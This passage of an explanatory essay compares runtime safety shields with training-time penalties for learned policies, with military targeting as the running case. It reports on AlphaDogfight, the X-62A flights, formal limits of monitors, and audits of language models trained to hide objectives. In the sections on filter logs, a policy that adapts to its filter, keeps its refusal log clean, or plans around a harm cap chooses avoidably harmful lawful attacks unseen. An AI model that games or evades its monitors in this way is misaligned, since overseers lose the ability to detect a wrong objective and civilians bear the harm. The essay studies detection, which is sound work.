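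*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared a multiplier with a shield on simulated machines, including an inverted pendulum and a small quadrotor drone. The policies chose both a control action and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits reduced communication and earned more reward. The shield predicted the machine's next state and switched to a backup controller if the prediction crossed a safety limit. The multiplier penalized the same predicted crossings but did not block them.

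On the three simpler machines, the shielded policies had no hard violations. The policies trained with a multiplier had violation rates of up to 35%, even at the best point in their training, and their waits were 21% to 52% shorter. By the end of training, the violation rate on the pendulum averaged 43%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, so the result depended heavily on the training run.

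The multiplier did much better on a more complicated three-dimensional quadrotor, where it produced no hard violations and performed about as well as the shield. An average limit therefore permits violations but does not always lead to them. The researchers used a different learning algorithm for the quadrotor, so the choice of algorithm may matter as much as the form of the limit.

### Removing the shield after training

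Engineers can combine the two methods by penalizing a policy during training whenever its shield intervenes. They hope the policy will learn to behave safely without the shield, and they can test this by switching the shield off after training.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. An ablation study removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. The researchers trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 setups, using different random seeds, which determine the chance events in training. One of the four researchers worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which also helped fund the study.

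In the main task, a simulated spacecraft started 100 to 150 meters from another and had to come within 20 meters of it at less than 0.2 meters per second. A speed limit became stricter as the craft got closer. One type of shield let a backup controller take over if the craft would otherwise break a limit. The researchers tested every trained agent 100 times with the shield on and 100 times with it off. With this shield and PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, the agents docked successfully at these rates:

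| Task | Penalty for interventions | Shield on | Shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The unpenalized agents in two dimensions had come to depend on the shield, whose backup controller took over for an average of 137 of the 483 steps in a run.

The penalty worked well in three dimensions, where agents did about equally well with and without the shield. In two dimensions, the success rate of penalized agents still dropped by 27 percentage points without the shield, possibly because the penalty was only 0.001 per intervention. An average run had 108 interventions, which reduced the reward by about 0.11 points, while docking earned a full point. But the same penalty was large enough in three dimensions, and Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of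 its size to future work.

Chance may explain some of the differences between setups. In two dimensions, the researchers trained four separate groups of agents without a shield but with a penalty for each violation. These groups should have been nearly identical, but their success rates without a shield ranged from 68% to 93%. Comparing the same agents with the shield on and off is therefore more reliable than comparing one group with another.

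The type of shield also mattered. In three dimensions, one projection-based shield intervened on every step, and penalized agents docked in 3% of tests with it and in none without it. The study's other learning algorithm rarely learned to dock, so it provides little evidence about dependence in this task.

A high docking rate could also hide unsafe behavior. In two-dimensional tests of another shield, unpenalized agents docked 85% of the time with the shield on and 83% with it off. With it off, they broke a safety limit on an average of 155 steps out of 230.

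Hamilton and colleagues concluded that agents sometimes come to depend on a shield, and that a well-designed reward generally matters more in training than a shield. Agents trained with only a penalty for violations were consistently among the best. But most groups of these agents averaged about one violation per run in the docking tasks, which would be far too many if each violation were an unlawful attack.

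*Safety Filtering While Training* describes a similar test with a simulated drone that had to follow a figure-eight path. The position limits were 5% smaller than the path, so perfect tracking would have broken them. The task is therefore a mild case of a reward conflicting with the rules. During training, the researchers reduced the reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction the filter made.

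Drones trained with a weak penalty had an average task score of 212.6 out of a possible 250 with the filter on and only 11.2 with it off. Those trained with a penalty 100 times stronger averaged 210.7 either way. But every group broke the limits once the researchers removed the filter, including the groups trained with the strongest penalties.

Drones trained and flown without the filter scored higher because they could follow the path outside the limits. Even with a fixed penalty for each violation equal to the highest reward for a step, drones broke a limit on about 75% of their training steps, compared with 0.2% for those trained with the filter. When the researchers flew some of the policies on a real drone with the filter on, those trained with the filter scored up to 20% higher than those trained without a filter or penalty.

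Haroon and colleagues also removed the shield before training instead of afterward. The average wait between control actions fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on the simpler quadrotor, which also strayed about three times as far from its target position. They concluded that the shield was essential, but they had removed the penalty for interventions at the same time, so the result cannot show how much each contributed. It is compatible with Hamilton and colleagues' finding that penalties account for much of the effect.

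These results make a filter failure more worrying for a targeting policy. A policy trained with an unpenalized veto might not have learned to avoid unlawful attacks, and one trained by a method that ignores interventions would still prefer attack A. Penalizing vetoes would probably help with A, but it would not make the policy prefer C to B, since the filter permits both.

### From AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

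The US military has tested learned policies in air combat, first in simulation and then in a real aircraft. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of an eight-team contest in which AI agents flew simulated F-16s in dogfights. An agent trained by reinforcement learning at Heron Systems, a small company, won the contest and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none.

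*AlphaDogfight Trials*, by the organizers DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), attributes Heron's success to aggressive and very accurate forward gun attacks. In earlier rounds against other AI agents, Heron flew straight at its opponent while firing and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

In training, pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart, and the rules also restrict the angle from which they can fire. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* reports that DARPA's dogfighting simulation included neither rule. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the program, said that both aircraft "were violating routinely". Banger, the human pilot, said that habits formed under those rules made him reluctant to fly so close, and that the agent could exploit his reluctance.

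The contest shows that a learned policy can completely lack a restraint that human pilots bring with them. Nobody had put the 500-foot rule into the agent's simulator, so nothing in its training discouraged it from flying closer. This was not a clear case of specification gaming, because the goal was to win, the agent won, and the safety rules would not apply in real combat. Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take such shots at an enemy.

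The contest set a minimum altitude. In earlier trials, Heron's agents went below it in almost half of defensive situations, and the team made fixing this its priority for the final. In the last fight, Banger descended to the minimum altitude to exploit this weakness, but the agent stayed above the limit. DeMay and colleagues note that the agents had perfect information about both aircraft, which a real fighter would not have.

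The research then moved to the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test new flight software. In September 2023, AI agents flew it against an F-16 with a human pilot, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes as the first such test in the air. The team began with defensive maneuvers, then moved to attacks and finally nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The training rules set a minimum distance of 500 feet.

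Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, said there were "no violations of the training rules", as quoted in The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight*. Officials have described several safeguards that could have contributed to this:

- **Training.** The agents learned in simulation, where the software rewarded correct behavior and corrected mistakes. The early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, and the team added them before the live dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.
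- **Safety software.** The team wrote safety algorithms for the AI pilot and put fail-safes in place, as Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports.
- **The aircraft's own limits.** The X-62A has built-in safety trips. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety study for a related flight test, treats them as a second runtime shield. An official quoted by AFRL called the design of the trip system key to testing updated agents within hours.
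- **Safety pilots.** People on board could switch the AI off. Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

The public accounts do not show which of these kept the agents within the rules. Officials have not published how often the safety software or the trips intervened, and they declined to say who won the dogfights. Frequent corrections by the software would be evidence for shields, while very rare ones would be evidence that the agents had learned the rules in training. Either way, the flights are encouraging evidence that a learned policy can fly aggressively within clear numerical limits, although only the organizations running the tests judged its compliance.

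*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a runtime filter on the X-62A passed all 14 of its flight tests in September 2024, including some in which pilots deliberately tried to break the safety limits. A human was flying, so the tests don't show how a learned policy would respond to the filter. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a filter combined with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

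The 500-foot rule also shows why it matters where engineers put a limit. Air forces want the rule in peacetime training but might drop it in war. If only a shield enforced it, switching off the shield would end the restriction at once, just as raising a filter's casualty limit would have an immediate effect. If the agent had learned the rule in training, its caution would probably last until someone retrained it, much as Banger's habits stayed with him in the simulator. That persistence would be inconvenient for a commander with good reason to drop a rule, but it would protect civilians if someone mistakenly removed a limit on harm.

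### Comparing the two methods

For a legal limit, the evidence favors using both methods, with the shield as the final check.

| | Runtime shield | Training-time constraint | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Blocks every forbidden action if the rules, the model and the facts are correct | At best, keeps average harm within the budget in conditions like those in training | The same guarantee as the shield alone |
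| If the filter fails | The policy may carry out forbidden actions, and may also lack skills that the shield supplied | There is no filter to fail, but single violations can occur at any time | Varies from almost no loss of skill to a large one, and violations can return |
| Effect on the objective | The ranking stays the same, and a perfect filter lets the policy pursue it as far as the rules allow | Puts a price on the harms included in the cost | Combines the price with the veto, but a penalty for refusals alone puts no price on permitted harm |
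| What the logs reveal | Refusals show some of what the policy would do without the filter | There are no refusals to record, but the final multiplier shows the price of harm at the budget | Refusals become rarer, which may hide a reward that is still wrong |

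## Can a filter that checks single actions reveal a wrong objective?

If a filter's log shows no refusals, the policy may have a sound objective, or it may have found the most harmful attacks the filter allows. Better legal rules would not necessarily help anyone tell which is true.

### Identical verdicts

A filter that checks single actions is a function φ(s, a). It takes a situation s and a proposed action a, and returns "permit" or "refuse". The reward is not one of its inputs. Let π₁ and π₂ be policies trained on different rewards. If both propose only permitted actions, then in every situation s

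φ(s, π₁(s)) = φ(s, π₂(s)) = permit.

Both logs repeat the same verdict, so no analysis of the verdicts can determine which reward is behind them.

In the five-option example, suppose that one policy chooses B 100 times and another chooses C 100 times. The filter permits every choice. The first policy produces a total harm of 900 and a total intended value of 0, while the second produces a total harm of 200 and a total intended value of 600. A more accurate filter would not separate them, because B does satisfy the rule. The verdicts can differ only if a situation arises in which the two objectives lead to actions that the rules treat differently.

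A log with no vetoes rules out a policy that always proposes an action the filter would veto. Suppose an investigator thinks a policy is equally likely to always propose A, always B or always C. After one permit, the investigator can rule out A, which the filter would have vetoed, but B and C remain equally likely. The probability of a wrong objective falls from two thirds to one half, and another 99 permits don't change it. If the policy was trained with the filter on, a permit doesn't rule out even a reward that ranks A first, because that reward can produce a policy that proposes B.

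Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe the same weakness in single-score tests of AI agents. In one example, researchers restricted a controller so that each output was either fully on or fully off. It scored as well as conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, although switching like that can damage real machines. A veto filter's verdict is an even coarser score because it has only two possible values.

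The argument applies only to verdicts. A log that also records the proposed actions would list B in one case and C in the other, and practical tests can use that difference.

### What behavior reveals about a reward

Even someone who knew what a policy does in every situation could not work out its exact reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified changes to a reward that never alter the best policy. One is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. Another is to add

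γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step, where s is the current situation, s′ the next one, and Φ any function that gives each situation a number. Over a long run, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. Every policy that starts there gains or loses the same amount, so their order stays the same. Any other change may alter the best policy, unless one assumes more about the environment.

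Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much uncertainty about the reward remains with each of several kinds of evidence. Someone who observes only the best actions cannot distinguish rewards that make the same actions best.

In the five-option example, one such pair is a reward equal to the military advantage R and a reward equal to the civilian harm H. Among the permitted options, B scores 9 on both R and H, while C scores 8 on R and 2 on H. Both rewards produce a policy that always picks B, so the record of its choices is the same whether the reward ignores civilian harm or encourages it.

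This ambiguity matters less for detecting a wrong objective than for identifying which one the policy learned. Both rewards are wrong, and a policy that keeps choosing B over C conflicts with the intended objective whichever reward it learned from. Skalse and colleagues also note that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same outcome.

A wrong objective is harder to detect when the policy behaves well. Suppose the reward is R − wH, where w is the weight on civilian harm and the intended weight is 1. In the example, C is the best permitted option for any weight between 1/7 and 2.5, so a policy trained with a weight of 0.2 would look correct. But suppose the policy then has to choose between an attack with an advantage of 10 and a harm of 8 and another with an advantage of 7 and a harm of 1, both of which the filter permits. The second attack scores higher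 under the intended objective, by 6 to 2, but the first scores higher under the policy's reward, by 8.4 to 6.8.

Skalse and colleagues suggest that evidence from several environments could reduce the ambiguity. They also prove that anything computed from a source of evidence is at least as ambiguous as the source. A filter computes its verdicts from situations and proposals, so the verdicts can't narrow down the reward any further than the proposals do.

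*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for language models: behavioral tests can reveal violations, but they do not guarantee that anyone can identify the underlying objective, partly because a model may respond to signs that it is being evaluated.

### Rules about one run and rules about many

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, published in 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program and stopping it before a violation. Such a monitor has a record of the program's steps so far. It has no information about future steps or about what the program could have done instead. Schneider proved that it can enforce a rule only if

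- the rule judges each run of the program by itself;
- a run that has broken the rule cannot make up for it later;
- every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a rule like this a safety property. One example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. A rule that nobody waits forever for a resource is not a safety property, because however long someone has waited, the wait could still end. A monitor can't enforce some safety properties. If a rule limits waiting to a certain number of seconds, stopping the program does not help, because time keeps passing.

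Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, studied rules about the whole set of runs a system can produce, which they call hyperproperties. One example is "the mean response time over all runs is below one second." A slow run would break the rule if it applied to each run separately, but here it is acceptable if enough of the others are fast. No finite set of observations can refute this rule, because more fast runs could always bring the mean down.

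The complaint that a policy systematically picks the more harmful lawful option has a similar structure. A single choice of B may have an innocent explanation, such as a bad estimate of C's harm. The complaint is about a tendency, which includes what the policy would do in situations that have not arisen. The average avoidable harm can also fall later. After 100 choices of B, the policy has caused an average of 7 more units of harm per decision than C would have. If it then chose C 900 times, that average would fall to 0.7.

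Noninterference, a hyperproperty from computer security, is an even closer parallel. It requires that the commands of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. Similarly, if a reward omits civilian harm, changing the harm has no effect on which permitted attack the policy prefers, as long as the set of permitted attacks stays the same. Security engineers want this independence, but in a targeting policy it is the defect. In both cases, demonstrating it requires at least two runs that differ in the relevant information, and each run may look normal by itself.

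The parallel depends partly on what counts as a run. If each mission is a run, a pattern across missions is a fact about a set of runs. If the weapon's whole period of service is one run, the total harm so far is a fact about that run, and a filter could track it. But under either definition, the filter has no record of what the policy would have done in other situations.

Hyperproperties are also harder to monitor. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains that a monitor must store the runs it has observed and repeatedly check the growing set. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022) studied monitors that correct a system's output without access to its internal workings. When runs arrive one after another without a known limit, as missions would, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every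 case. They found algorithms for simpler cases, including safety properties, so a useful filter that works across missions may still be possible.

### When the policy proposes forbidden actions

The verdicts can differ once a policy proposes something unlawful. If the policy proposes A, it probably ranks A above every permitted option. In the example, that ranking shows that the reward is wrong, because A has an intended value of −4 and holding fire has 0.

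Refusals can also result from faulty sensors or mistakes in the filter, so their frequency matters. Suppose the filter refuses 1% of proposals from a policy with a sound objective and 5% from a policy with a misspecified one. If the proposals are independent, five refusals in 100 would be about 62 times as likely under the misspecified objective, while no refusals in 100 would be about 62 times as likely under the sound one.

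Investigators would rarely know these rates, and training can make them equal. A policy that has learned to avoid refusals may have a rate of 1% whatever its reward, in which case the number of refusals carries no information about the objective. This is why Langlois and Everitt saw an advantage in learning methods that keep proposing an exploit after a supervisor has blocked it.

Refusals of A also reveal nothing about how the policy ranks B and C, so a penalty that stops those refusals can leave the rest of the reward wrong.

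### When the filter keeps a running total

Schneider's conditions allow a monitor to use memory. The ban on sending messages after reading a file needs only a record of whether the program has read one, and a cap on total harm needs a running sum. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts a filter that keeps a running sum with a fixed shield, which applies the same threshold throughout and cannot express a cumulative limit. The filter can be permissive early on and tighten as harm accumulates, but its protection still depends on accurate harm estimates and a workable fallback.

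Counting attacks together has some legal support. In its *Kupreškić* judgment of 2000, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia suggested that when repeated attacks each fall into a gray area between lawful and unlawful, their cumulative effect may mean that they are not "in keeping with international law", according to a summary by the tribunal (ICTY). The judges wrote only that this conclusion "might be warranted", so the judgment is a weak basis for any particular cap.

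In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) built filters with memory, called shields, for decisions about people. In one example, a company hires a customer service team in a country with two official languages. The numbers of speakers of each language may differ by at most 10% of the team's size. A program recommends whom to hire, and the shield counts past decisions and overrides a recommendation when necessary, at the lowest expected cost. The shield needs no access to the program's internal workings. In experiments with a fixed number of decisions, the results met the fairness limit in every run. Versions that checked fairness at regular intervals needed an extra assumption about how often members of each group would appear.

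A cap on harm could work the same way. The next table shows a policy making 100 decisions in the five-option example. In three of the rows, the filter also refuses any attack that would raise the total harm above 500.

| Policy | Cap | Refusals | Total harm | Total intended value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proposes C | 500 | None | 200 | 600 |
| Picks the best-scoring permitted option | None | None | 900 | 0 |
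| The same, without planning for the cap | 500 | From the 56th decision | 499 | 141 |
| Plans for the cap | 500 | None | 494 | 348 |

The cap exposes a difference between the first and third policies. After 55 choices of B, the total harm is 495, and the filter starts to refuse B. The policy that always proposes C never gets near the cap. But hitting the cap doesn't prove that the objective is wrong, since heavy fighting could also lead to this if every important target were close to civilians.

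The fourth policy is harder to catch because it never receives a refusal. It maximizes the total reward under the cap by choosing B 42 times and C 58 times. It receives the same verdicts as the policy with the intended objective, although it does more than twice the harm. Giving the filter memory has therefore moved the problem from single attacks to totals. If the count restarts with each mission, a policy can also use most of its allowance every time without the verdicts showing it.

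Hard caps also don't move a result toward a goal within the limits, a weakness that *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) addresses. For example, a system might choose which of two companies' advertisements to display, with the goal of giving each a 50% share. A simple shield that keeps one company's share between 40% and 60% intervenes only when the next decision would break a limit, so the share can stay at 40% indefinitely. An energy shield instead overrides decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the share moves further from the goal. Under suitable conditions, this keeps the share within the limits with high probability and brings it to the goal in the long run.

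A similar filter could reduce average harm to below the legal maximum. But commanders would have good reason to object if it blocked a necessary and lawful attack by chance.

### When the filter receives the alternatives

If the filter receives the other options along with B, it could use a rule against needlessly harmful choices to reject B and permit C. The two policies that had identical logs would then get different verdicts at the first decision.

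Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) developed a general version of this idea in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*. To check some rules, a monitor must compare what happened with another possible run, which it may never observe. Their method gives the monitor a generator, a program that constructs the missing runs. For example, when several processes use a shared data store at once, the monitor can construct versions in which the same operations happen one at a time and check whether any version matches the observed results.

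For a weapon, the generator would list the other attacks available at that moment. If it included attacks that the forces could not really carry out, the filter would wrongly flag the policy for ignoring them. If it left out feasible ones, the filter would approve attacks that cause avoidable harm, which is a particular risk when the policy itself supplies the list.

The filter also needs a rule for how much advantage is worth giving up to reduce harm. If it compares only attacks with equal advantage, B still passes because its advantage is one point higher than C's. If the rule allows a one-point loss of advantage, the filter refuses B. That rule includes a judgment about the intended objective, so the filter can detect the mistake only because someone has built in some information about what commanders want.

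The filter cannot detect harms left out of its calculation, such as the loss of a town's water, no matter how many alternatives it compares. Even if it correctly refuses B, one refusal does not show whether the cause was the reward, a perception error or incomplete training. Repeated refusals in varied situations would make a wrong reward a more likely explanation.

### Limiting damage without finding the cause

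A filter can limit harm even if nobody discovers that the objective is wrong. The cap of 500 reduced the total from 900 to 499 using only the estimated harm of each attack. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a method designed to keep the safety calculation separate from the reward. The method treats the remaining budget as part of the situation, calculates in advance whether that budget is enough to finish safely, and removes actions that would use too much of it. *ProSh* (2025) describes a shield that can take any policy of a certain class and mix in the action estimated to be safest when necessary. This limits the expected harm, but not the harm in each run.

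WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* reports that on August 1, 2012, a router at the US trading firm Knight Capital ran discontinued code and sent over 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

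The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Knight lacked two relevant controls. One would have compared the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it, which could have detected the fault. The other would have blocked orders once the firm exceeded a preset limit on its total capital at risk, which could have reduced the loss even if nobody understood what had gone wrong. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them.

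The case involved a software fault rather than a learned policy, so it supports setting limits on totals but provides little evidence about misspecified rewards. Money is also easier to count than the harm from an attack.

An undetected wrong objective causes problems even when the cap works. In the table, the policy that does not plan ahead uses almost the whole allowance on its first 55 attacks, none of which is better than holding fire under the intended objective. If an important target then appeared, the filter might have to block an attack that would cause even 2 units of harm. Commanders would be under pressure to raise the cap, and unless someone had found the fault in the reward, the policy would use the extra allowance on B too.

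## Tests that could reveal a wrong objective

To find a fault in the reward, investigators need information that the verdicts don't contain. The weapon's records may already contain some of it, such as which attacks the policy proposed and how much harm the filter expected from each. For the rest, investigators have to reconstruct the alternatives, count the dead or experiment on the policy. There appears to be no public record of anyone doing this with a learned targeting policy, so the methods below come mostly from economics and research on language models.

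Three simple measures already tell the options in the five-option example apart:

| Policy always proposes | Vetoes in 100 decisions | Expected harm as a share of the filter's limit | Extra harm compared with the least harmful option of similar value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 140% | 12 |
| B | None | 100% | 7 |
| C | None | 25% | 0 |

In the last column, an option has similar value if its reward is at least 80% of the proposed attack's. In this example, reward also stands for military advantage.

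### The veto log

A policy that doesn't account for its filter and proposes A produces 100 vetoes, which is a clear warning. A log with no vetoes is ambiguous because it could come from a policy that has adapted to the filter and proposes B, or from one that proposes C.

Sorting vetoes by rule and place helps to find their cause. If 38 of the 40 vetoes in a log concern the same hospital, the likely cause is an error in the map or the recognition software. If the 40 are spread over 30 places and nearly all come from the proportionality rule, a reward that undervalues civilian harm is a better explanation.

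A log with no vetoes is only weak evidence that the policy rarely proposes unlawful attacks. After 100 independent decisions without a veto, investigators can be 95% confident only that the policy proposes such attacks less than about 3% of the time.

Engineers could train a second copy of the policy in a simulator, with the same reward but no filter, so that it doesn't adapt to vetoes, and then check its proposals against the filter's rules. The copy would learn to propose A, and the check would record 100 vetoes. This would show that the reward ranks A highest even if the fielded policy had never proposed it.

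The copy's results can still be misleading. A reward may be wrong about A but rank the permitted options correctly, in which case the warning matters only if the filter fails. If no unlawful attack happens to score well, the copy will propose B and produce another clean log even if the reward is wrong.

### Crowding just below a limit

Economists look for a related pattern in tax records. When crossing an income threshold costs people money, an unusual number of them may report an income just below it. In 2008, Justin McCrary published a test for a jump in the number of cases at a threshold. In 2016, Henrik Kleven reviewed related "bunching" methods, which estimate how many extra cases have gathered near a threshold by comparing the actual count with a smooth curve.

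For a targeting policy, the test would use each proposal's expected harm divided by the limit that applied to it. An attack with 18 expected deaths under a limit of 20 scores 90%. Investigators would sort the proposals into bins 5 percentage points wide, fit a smooth curve to the bins well below the limit, and extend the curve to the last bin.

Suppose the curve predicts 50 proposals between 95% and 100% of the limit, and the log contains 240 in that range, an excess of 190. If the proposals were independent, chance would typically move a count of 50 by about seven in either direction, so luck can't explain the difference.

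McCrary's comparison of the two sides of a threshold would not work on a log of approved attacks. The filter removes everything above the limit, so the count drops to zero there whatever the reward is. The bunching methods avoid this problem if investigators fit the curve only to the bins below the limit, although they then have to rely on the curve's shape near the limit.

Even a large excess can have an innocent explanation:

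- **Rounding.** If analysts round their estimates to the nearest five deaths and the limit is 20, everything from 18 to 22 lands exactly on the limit.
- **Corrections by the filter.** A filter that replaces a refused attack with the nearest permitted one creates a crowd by itself. Investigators need the original proposals to rule this out.
- **Repetition.** The 240 proposals might be 12 attacks that the policy proposed 20 times each.
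- **Careful redesign.** A smaller weapon may have brought an attack from far above the limit to just below it, with no way to reduce the harm further.
- **The targets themselves.** If the enemy has put its headquarters among apartment buildings, every useful attack may be close to the limit.

Engineers can rule out some of these explanations by replaying the same situations in a simulator with a different limit. If the limit moves from 20 to 17 and the cluster of values moves with it, rounding to the nearest five is not the cause. But the cluster would also move if it came from a filter's corrections or from careful redesign, so this test can't rule those out.

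The test can also miss a wrong objective. A policy crowds against the limit only if slightly more harm tends to bring slightly more reward and it has enough options to get close. In the bridge example, the filter might set no limit on damage to the water supply, so crowding could not occur there. Like a positive multiplier during training, crowding is evidence of pressure against a limit, but investigators still have to find out whether the commander would have wanted those attacks.

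### The least harmful option of similar value

A more direct test compares each proposal with what else was available. For a proposed attack a, the avoidable harm is

E(a) = H(a) − min H(b), over all available b with M(b) ≥ (1 − δ)M(a),

where M is military advantage, H is expected civilian harm, and δ is the share of the advantage that the commander would give up to reduce harm. The available attacks include a itself, so E is never negative.

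The result depends heavily on the tolerance, δ. At 10%, an alternative to B needs an advantage of at least 8.1. C has 8, so it doesn't qualify, and B appears to cause no avoidable harm. At 20%, C qualifies, and B's avoidable harm is 7 units. At 70%, D qualifies too, and even C, the intended choice, appears to cause 2 units of avoidable harm. Commanders should therefore choose the tolerance before anyone calculates the result, and investigators should report how the result changes at nearby tolerances.

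A filter could make the same comparison during an operation, but investigators working afterward have more time and can get the list of alternatives from a source other than the policy. That list, too, should include only attacks the forces could have carried out with the information they had at the time.

A long list of alternatives can make harm look avoidable when it isn't. Suppose there are 50 alternatives, each with a true expected harm of 5, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the 50 estimates will be about 0.5 on average. A policy that picked any of these attacks would seem to have caused about 4.5 units of avoidable harm, even though all 50 have the same expected harm. A second, independent estimate of the apparent best alternative would expose most of this error.

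As with refusals, a pattern across many kinds of situations is stronger evidence than one large value of E, and the calculation still covers only the harms in H.

### Harm measured after the attack

The crowding test and the comparison with alternatives both rely on estimates made before the attack. Counts of civilian harm on the ground don't depend on those estimates, so they can reveal harms that the designers didn't think to include in the reward. For example, if a town's clinics fill with cases of waterborne disease after a series of bridge strikes, investigators have a reason to look for something missing from the reward.

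The basic calculation compares the total harm observed with the total expected. A difference alone does not indicate that the reward is wrong, because a filter produces a difference even when its estimates are right on average.

Suppose there are 200 possible attacks and the limit is 10 deaths per attack. Half of the attacks would kill 6 people each and half would kill 12. In each group, half of the estimates are 4 too low and half are 4 too high. The less harmful attacks all pass, with estimates of 2 or 10. The 50 more harmful attacks with an estimate of 8 also pass. The approved attacks are estimated to cause 1,000 deaths in total but would actually cause 1,200, which is 20% more.

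If a policy then selects only from the 50 underestimated attacks, perhaps because larger attacks score higher, the real harm is 50% above the estimate. A useful test therefore compares the policy's attacks with other attacks that passed the same filter, such as those chosen by a human staff. If real harm exceeded the estimate by 50% for the policy's attacks but by only 20% for the staff's, that would suggest that the policy tends to select attacks that the filter underestimates. The cause could be a wrong reward or training that rewarded the filter's mistakes, and this comparison would not show which.

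Comparing expected deaths with actual deaths can reveal a wrong objective only after people have died, and it requires many attacks and good access to the sites. If ten attacks are each expected to kill two people, the total should be about 20, but 26 could plausibly be due to chance. Investigators may be unable to reach a site, and deaths from disease weeks later are hard to attribute to one strike. Armed forces often don't collect the data, as the wars in Iraq and Gaza showed.

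An October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggests that follow-up is uncertain for newer systems too. The GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three of the officials did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers.

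The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, has new material on reducing civilian harm. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, notes that the document is unclassified but not public. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it requires staff to compare estimates with later counts.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Auditors can also experiment on a model to find out what it has learned to pursue. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score such models, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the only one that failed had no access to the model's parameters or training data.

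*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of this kind. The researchers gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated the audit 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

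The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another AI write many varied opening passages, which the target model continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

Success depended heavily on how the model had acquired its behavior. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behavior, but its advantage over ordinary conversation largely disappeared on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a stronger one might do better.

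Little of this transfers directly to a targeting policy that turns sensor readings into actions, because auditors cannot question it or have it continue a text. They could still read its internal activity, but the tools for that were less successful here. The 2025 lesson about access probably does transfer. An auditor may find a missing term in an afternoon by reading the reward function, but must infer it from behavior if given only the finished weapon.

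### Changing a belief, or a fact

Even a model with no hidden behavior may be doing the right thing only because it expects a reward for it. The test mentioned earlier, which sets a model's grader against its users or developers, measures this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. The grader favors a certain behavior in the first copy's documents and opposes it in the second's. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two copies show the behavior, the measure is

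Δ = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)).

A large positive Δ means that the model sides with its grader.

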